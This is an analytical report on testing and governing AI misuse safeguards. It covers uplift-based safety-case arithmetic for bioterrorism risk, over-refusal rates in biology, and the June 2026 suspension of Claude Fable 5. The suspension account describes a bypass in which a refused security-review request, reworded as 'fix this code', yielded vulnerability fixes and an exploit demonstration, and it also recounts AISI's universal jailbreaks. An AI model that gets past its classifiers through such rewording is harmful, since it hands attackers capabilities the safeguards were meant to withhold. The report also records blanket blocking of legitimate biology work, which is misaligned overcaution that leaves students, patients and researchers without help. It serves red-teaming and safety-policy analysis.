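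Developers need to fix a reported bypass, but the fix alone doesn't show that the safeguard now holds. They learn more by having testers start again and measuring how long the next bypass takes. If the first took six hours and the next takes sixty, the system has become harder to break. If the next also takes six, the developer has fixed one weakness among many. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 looks more like the second case.

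OpenAI released GPT-5.6 anyway. The company aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" on finding a universal jailbreak. AISI's specialists needed only a few hours, which falls short of that aim, though outsiders may need much longer. OpenAI also relies on monitoring and bans to stop long projects. A safety case is needed to judge whether those measures reduce the danger enough, because a jailbreak test alone can't show that.

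### What legitimate biologists pay

A safeguard that blocks everything will pass any jailbreak test, so testers also have to measure how often it blocks honest users. The 0.05% false positive rate reported for Anthropic's classifiers is an average over a month of ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of those users never ask about pathogens. As a hypothetical example, if one request in a thousand came from a working biologist and the classifiers blocked half of those and nothing else, the average would still be 0.05%. Developers should therefore report false positives separately for the professions that a classifier affects most.

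Fable 5 shows how much legitimate use a safeguard can block. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology requests blocked rather than delay the whole model for weeks or months while refining the classifier. Students, patients and researchers all lost help. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier.

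After the 7 August update, Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and give doctors more help. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Much of that work can't avoid dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Better-worded rules helped people whose questions were clearly harmless, but could do much less for researchers whose requests look like an attacker's.

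In OpenAI's tests of its models' own refusals, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 30% of harmless requests about advanced biology, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 1%. But over the same period, the share of the most dangerous biology requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. OpenAI can accept this increase more easily because a separate monitoring system checks the answers, and that system caught 94.8% of the cases in its biology test. Because safety now depends more on the monitors, they need the hardest testing.

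Safeguards need new adversarial testing each time they are loosened. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, the service blocked all of FAR.AI's plainly worded requests. Three weeks later, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and verified that the new version would still generally block harmful requests and dual-use research. Neither that check nor FAR.AI's clean result in biology from July establishes whether disguised requests that the earlier, wider safety margin would have caught now get through.

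## Estimating the remaining risk in a safety case

A jailbreak test measures how much work it takes to get past a safeguard, but not whether that work would put off enough attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which researchers from Redwood Research, AISI and elsewhere published in May 2025, connects the two. It imagines a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm, and sets out an argument that safeguards keep the added harm below a stated level:

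1. Set a threshold T, such as a number of expected deaths per year.
2. Estimate the yearly harm if the model didn't exist, and again if anyone could use it without safeguards.
3. Have testers measure how long it takes to get dangerous answers past the safeguards.
4. Add that time to attackers' projects and estimate how many would still finish.
5. Compare the added harm with T, and repeat the comparison for as long as the model is in use.

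AISI's short summary *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the link between test results and a risk estimate as the main contribution. Setting T comes first because company policies mostly describe risk levels in words. The paper suggests that a dangerous model with safeguards should pose no more risk than a less capable model without them.

### Measuring the effort

Experts in the field write harmful requests that cover each stage of the attacker's project. Testers try to get answers, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester showing how many answers they obtained in a given time.

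The testers have several advantages over a real novice. They are experienced at jailbreaking, can start with the easiest requests and may buy jailbreaks on the black market. Under the paper's proposal, the developer would pay them for succeeding and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company, since shareholders would profit from an early release.

Bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. Testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time needed to open new accounts. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

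### The uplift model

For each scenario, the yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage per success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance that someone who works for time t succeeds. This is the earlier formula for expected harm with persistence added. The model's contribution is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model. (The paper's equation for the no-model case uses the curve for the unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

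Safeguards change p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a day, and getting r answers past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some give up first. The paper names six assumptions behind this:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- Attackers start a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly.
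- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The model affects risk only through the time an attacker needs.
- Attackers ask the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unguarded model.
- They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The paper admits that some of these are false, but argues that a developer can choose inputs that make the errors overstate the risk. Choosing such an input is difficult for the number of attempts, because a capable model or a famous jailbreak may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* uses a related model, in which people weigh the value of a capability against the cost of getting it, so more people find it worth pursuing as the cost falls. A safety case that assumes a fixed number of attempts will therefore go out of date.

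### A worked example

The paper gives no values for a, D or T, so the example below uses the estimate of harm from a GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Righetti considers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic. He estimates a 0.15% yearly chance that they succeed without further help from AI, and 2,000 expected deaths a year.

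He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The yearly chance rises to 1.0% and expected deaths to 14,000. A model with these abilities and no safeguards therefore adds 12,000 expected deaths a year.

Two inputs come from the example safety case: novices benefit from at most three answers a day, and the developer repairs known jailbreaks every 24 hours. The remaining inputs are invented:

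- An attacker with an unguarded model needs 60 days.
- Attackers who reach day 60 are willing to continue for another 60 days on average, with the same chance of giving up each day.
- Those who give up on the model have only the chance of success they would have had without it.
- T is 1,000 added deaths a year.

Suppose testers need three days to find a jailbreak, which then works for one day before the developer blocks it. An attacker spends four days to get one day's answers, so a 60-day project takes 240 days. Of the attackers who would have worked for 60 days, 5% (e^(−180/60)) will work for another 180. The added harm falls from 12,000 deaths to about 600, which is below T.

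If nobody repairs the jailbreak, the attacker spends those three days only once. The project then takes 63 days, 95% of the attackers persist, and the model still adds about 11,400 deaths. The testers measure the same time to find a jailbreak in both cases, so that measurement is of little use without knowing how long the jailbreak keeps working.

### What changes the answer most

| Change to the example | Added deaths a year |
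|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Half the uplift | 300 |
| Twice as many attempts | 1,200 |
| Testers need 1.5 days per jailbreak instead of 3 | 2,700 |
| Repairs take 2 days instead of 1 | 2,700 |
| Repairs take a week | 7,800 |

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the harm, but doubling the repair time more than quadruples it, because attackers finish their projects sooner and far more of them persist. A developer can't control the number of attackers, but it can reduce the harm by repairing jailbreaks faster. It has to notice a jailbreak first, and an attacker who keeps one private may be able to use it for more than a day.

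The result also depends on how long the most persistent attackers keep trying. In the example, half of those who work for 60 days would continue to day 102, and about one in 160 would last a year. Suppose instead that the share still working after t days falls in proportion to 1/t. Half would then continue to day 120, only slightly later, but one in six would last a year. With the same safeguards, the model would add 3,000 deaths, three times the threshold. To get back below it, the developer would need safeguards that take testers 11 days per jailbreak instead of about two and a half.

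### Where ordinary refusal stops being enough

In the same model, a high average refusal rate gives little protection against attackers who persist. If an AI model refuses 99% of attempts, an attacker needs 100 attempts per answer on average. At a minute each, three answers take five hours, or five-eighths of a working day. The project then takes 97.5 days instead of 60, and the added harm falls from 12,000 deaths to about 6,400. An attacker who automates the attempts or reuses wording that worked would lose much less time.

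Refusal of this kind keeps the harm below 1,000 deaths only if the model without safeguards would add fewer than about 1,900 deaths. Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths is for a scenario in which the share of graduates who can make the virus rises by ten percentage points. If deaths grow in proportion to that rise, ordinary refusal stops meeting the threshold when the rise reaches about 1.6 points. This estimate is rough because his scenario also includes help with planning and greater motivation to try.

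A gain that small is very hard to detect. Righetti assumes that about 1% of these graduates could already make the virus, so researchers would be looking for a rise from 1% to 2.6%. They would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of finding it, and the Active Site trial had fewer than 80 per group.

Righetti concludes that a model with the full ten-point effect would probably need targeted safeguards. He points out that 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion, which he takes as OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. However, that threshold doesn't set an acceptable level of expected damage per year.

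### When a jailbreak becomes public

Safeguards can fail suddenly after release, so the paper simulates a universal jailbreak that everyone learns about at once. Simulated attackers start at random times and progress slowly until the jailbreak appears. For each attacker, the simulation then finds the point at which a user of the unguarded model would have the same chance of success as the attacker, and continues from there at that user's faster pace.

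In the worked example, someone 120 days into a 240-day project has made as much progress as an unguarded user makes in 30 days. After the jailbreak, that person needs 30 more days instead of 120. (The paper's pseudo-code appears to count the earlier progress twice, which would overstate the risk.)

The simulation assumes that the jailbroken model behaves exactly like one with no safeguards, and that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. It also assumes that a person's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and the model they have. This leaves out, for example, any difference between someone who has learned the laboratory skills and someone who has only collected answers.

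With the paper's settings, risk took three months to rise above the threshold. The paper therefore considers a one-month response time short enough, provided the developer is willing to restrict access if it can't repair the safeguards. It calls the one-month figure arbitrary, and how long risk takes to pass the threshold depends on the inputs. In the worked example, people near the end of their projects immediately progress four times as fast, so the rate jumps from 600 to 2,400 deaths a year and passes the threshold on the first day.

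Repairing a jailbreak also doesn't undo the harm from answers people have already obtained. The paper's simulation never repairs the jailbreak, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm those answers cause after a repair. In the worked example, a public jailbreak that lasts 30 days eventually adds about 1,000 expected deaths, most of them from projects that finish after the repair. One that lasts seven days adds about 160. A developer choosing a response time should therefore include the harm that occurs after the repair.

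### Harms that need only a few answers

The paper concedes that this argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or happen within days. Computer worms are an example. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

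An attacker who needs only one exploit can finish before a daily repair takes effect. In that case, the safety case needs evidence that getting even the first useful answer requires more resources than the attacker has. This is a much stricter test of the safeguard.

### Can anyone know the inputs?

The strongest reason to distrust these estimates is that too few attacks have occurred to check them. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave a lower median of 8,000, but their range was almost as wide. He notes that experts using similar models have reached opposite conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

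Trials can improve some of the inputs. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure uplift as standard practice, since current evaluations rely mostly on benchmarks, outside annotations and red-teaming. But Zhang warns that trial results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt, and that people often act on results without knowing where those assumptions fail. Trials also recruit volunteers, so they can't measure how long someone who wants to kill people would keep trying.

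*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calls its own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer can use pessimistic values, although too much pessimism would lead it to raise false alarms and restrict harmless products. The argument is convincing when the uplift model is used to compare safeguards, because slow repairs are dangerous whether the AI model without safeguards would add 1,000 deaths or 100,000. It is much less convincing when the uplift model is used to prove that an AI model falls just below a threshold.

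### Arguments written to fit a decision

Uncertain inputs also make it easy for a company to reach the answer it wants. Suppose testers in the worked example need two days per jailbreak. The model fails using Righetti's own median, which gives 1,600 added deaths, but passes using his reviewers' median, which gives 800. A company could defend either choice, but one with a launch date has a reason to prefer the reviewers' median.

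Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that confirms a decision someone has already made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that safety cases for AI risk this because most of them begin after development, when the developer wants to justify a release. In aviation, the safety case covers design decisions from the start, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI model's safety case should likewise cover the decision whether to leave dangerous biological information in the training data.

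Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases distort people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that developers making a proper safety case gather evidence about risks throughout development. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that writing out an argument is a good way to stress-test it, because readers can see which claims lack support.

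Both replies depend on the company being willing to accept an unfavourable answer. The company can make that willingness more credible by fixing T, its input sources and its testing rules before it sees any results. Gupta and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for uplift trials, for much the same reason. Publishing the calculation also helps. Righetti's model and the one in the example safety case both have online versions where readers can change the inputs.

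### What developers did in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun to explore documents modelled on safety cases and ways to estimate remaining risk from safeguard tests. Amazon used its uplift trial to inform decisions about safeguards and release, but the trial didn't estimate how much harm would remain.

OpenAI went further in September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The proposal mainly addresses the risk of a model misbehaving during training, so it wouldn't show whether safeguards can stop malicious users.

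OpenAI's November approach covers misuse. 日本時事新聞 reports that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The most capable models also undergo outside testing. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject the recommendation.

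Outside reviewers have found little quantified reasoning to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for its risk modelling method, because the developer had not defined a method or said how it would use red-teaming findings in its risk estimates. MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's biological and chemical assessment dealt with what the model could do. No developer appears to have published a misuse safety case with a numerical threshold and estimates of the number of attackers and the remaining harm, so outsiders can't yet tell how close any released model is to the limit its developer would accept.

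## Judging a newly found jailbreak: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Even a developer with a good safety case has to expect someone to find a bypass after release, and must then decide quickly how serious it is. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one bypass that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 went offline for nearly three weeks.

### From release to suspension

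Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only a small number of vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

People reported bypasses almost at once. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies of AISI, whose team built a jailbreak within a few hours that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with its tools. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak.

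The White House acted on a different report, from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday evening to describe how it had jailbroken the model, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was told to take both models down within 90 minutes but was given no details of the threat.

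The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access.

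### What the bypass produced

Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. The public account of Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who founded Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the report privately.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues". They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. They turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, using several manual steps.

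Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris may be describing the same thing, since a script that tests a fix often has to try the attack the fix is meant to stop.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model tested could also write the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had already noted that other public models could find such flaws without a bypass. Whether a model needs a bypass matters because one that would have refused the request is a poor baseline for judging what the jailbreak added.

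Anthropic described what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work. This is fair for the repairs but less so for the exploit demonstration, because writing exploits is in the high-risk category that Anthropic wants Fable's classifiers to block. A safeguard therefore seems to have failed, even though an attacker would have gained nothing they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5.

### The government's case

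David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said that Fable is Mythos with guardrails and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks added that the controls could end once Anthropic fixed the problem.

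This argument applies even if the first results of a bypass aren't dangerous. If guardrails are all that makes a powerful model safe to sell, a bypass is alarming until someone knows how much it unlocks, and attackers may find out first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. According to Fortune (2026), officials heard Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same and still held that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

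The government may have had another reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable's guardrails doesn't justify withdrawing Mythos from its users, since Anthropic had already vetted them and deliberately given them looser safeguards.

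The order was also badly matched to the danger of a jailbreak. It restricted access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, American criminals could have kept using the bypass. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the order, and Anthropic says the letter didn't specify the security concern. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials had stronger evidence than Amazon's report.

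AISI's result would have supported the government's position better, since it involved malicious answers and actions instead of repairs. Anthropic said in its statement that the bypasses disclosed to it had produced either benign responses or minor findings with no uplift specific to Mythos. It named AISI among its testers but didn't explain how AISI's jailbreak fitted that description. Weaker models might have given the same malicious answers, but Davies's public description is too brief to establish whether they would.

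### The objections from Anthropic and defenders

Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. An administration official partly answered this by telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set. On that view, the strict standard applied only to models at or above Mythos's level, though competitors were bound to reach it.

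Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that requires a transparent process and decisions based on technical grounds. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, made a similar complaint and asked whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. Sacks denied that the decision was linked to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

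Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The latter description understates the lead in exploit-writing that Epoch AI found. Their claim that people could reproduce the reported results with other commercial and open models is better supported.

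Moussouris objected more fundamentally that Amazon had found nothing to fix. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argues that a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. The blogger thezvi likewise says in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the system worked as intended. But Fable 5 had refused a plain request for a security review, then revealed much the same information when the researchers reworded the request. If the second answer was acceptable, Anthropic had mistakenly set its classifier to block information it was willing to provide.

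### What the comparison with weaker models leaves open

Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it doesn't rule out that "fix this code" could also get the model to find harder ones. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which is a sensible way to check whether a bypass works but a poor way to measure the most it can do.

In a hypothetical example, Fable 5 can find 90 of the 100 flaws in a large program, and the best alternative model can find 60 of those 90. If testers try the bypass only on flaws from those 60, they will conclude that it adds nothing. But the bypass might also get Fable 5 to find the other 30, which are the flaws Anthropic most wants to keep from attackers. To find out, testers would have to try the bypass on flaws that weaker models reliably miss.

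Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published results compare models only on the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI's assessment is better evidence than Anthropic's opinion alone, but it covers the safeguards as a whole, and the public knows of it through Anthropic.

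### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported the next day that some agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, while the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet approved its return. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

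In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. According to the company, the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws and written the same exploit demonstration. For the code in Amazon's report, the new classifier therefore mostly changes which Anthropic model handles the request. It could prevent real harm only when the code contains flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, a case the published comparison left out.

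Anthropic admits in its announcement that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She expects that most of the organisations in greatest need of help will never qualify for Mythos, and that other American companies will make their own safeguards oversensitive to avoid a similar order.

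Moussouris compares this with the 1990s, when US rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. The comparison works best for abilities that attackers can get elsewhere, such as those in Amazon's report. It is weaker for new exploits, where the leading models still had an advantage that safeguards could deny to attackers. She wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders or use a lot of computing power.

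### A scale for grading jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences |
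| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Reviewers add the scores and convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.

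A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers gets a lower score for capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. This makes sense for attackers who have to judge the answers themselves, but the score could be too low when software can automatically test each exploit and discard the failures.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, because the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. The first reason is important for cyberattacks, where a single exploit can be enough and the breadth score would understate the severity of the technique that produced it.

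### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

The earlier Log4Shell example shows how the axes work together. The flaw was in widely used logging software and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbreak had let a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the capability gain would be high.

If the technique finds only that flaw, it scores zero for breadth. Reviewers could still raise the overall level, because the draft lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

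If someone uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Any scanner can now find the flaw, so a safeguard that blocked the answer would prevent almost nothing, even though an unpatched server is just as vulnerable as it was in 2021 and breaking into it could do as much damage.

A jailbreak's score can also rise. A secret technique that took specialists months to find scores zero for discoverability, but gets the full score once somebody posts it online. A developer therefore has to regrade a jailbreak when the technique leaks, and can lower the grade when other tools can do what the jailbreak makes possible.

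Anthropic's results would put Amazon's bypass at CJS-0 because they showed no capability gain. The bypass would score high for discoverability, since anyone could type "fix this code", but that score wouldn't count without a gain. If testers found that the same prompt also exposed flaws no other model could find, the gain would rise above zero and the high discoverability score would make the grade worse. The grade therefore depends heavily on which code the testers try.

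Anthropic wrote this rule just after a dispute in which the rule supports its position. The rule is still sound, but a developer shouldn't be the only one to measure capability gain for its own product. Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. The promise doesn't define "significant", but an agreed scale could do so.

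Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners were helping to develop the draft scale, but that doesn't commit them to using it. A government could also accept every score and still order a suspension. Anthropic has said it would start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It has also opened a programme through which researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

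### Which bypasses should count

The disagreement was partly about what the word "jailbreak" means. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, when Anthropic rejected an earlier claim about Fable 5, it said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Amazon's technique meets the ordinary definition but, on the published evidence, not Anthropic's stricter one. A developer can avoid much of this confusion by reporting separately which safeguard failed and what the attacker gained.

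A government can quickly apply a standard that tolerates no bypass at all, without knowing much about what the model can do. But no current developer could meet that standard. It would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market too, since AISI's universal jailbreaks of that model were a much more serious weakness than the one Amazon reported.

The better standard is that no plausible attacker can find a bypass that adds dangerous capability. This standard takes longer to apply, and the government was right that a model may be doing harm while its developer investigates. How readily a developer assumes that a bypass is harmless should depend on what the safeguard protects. Software can check within minutes whether an exploit works, but nobody can safely check whether a recipe for a pathogen works, so a developer should treat a biological bypass as serious until it has good evidence that it isn't.

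Developers also have options between leaving a model unchanged and withdrawing it. On 12 June Anthropic could have sent all requests to repair code to Opus 4.8 while testers tried Amazon's technique on harder flaws. This would have annoyed many programmers, but Fable 5 would have stayed available for everything else.
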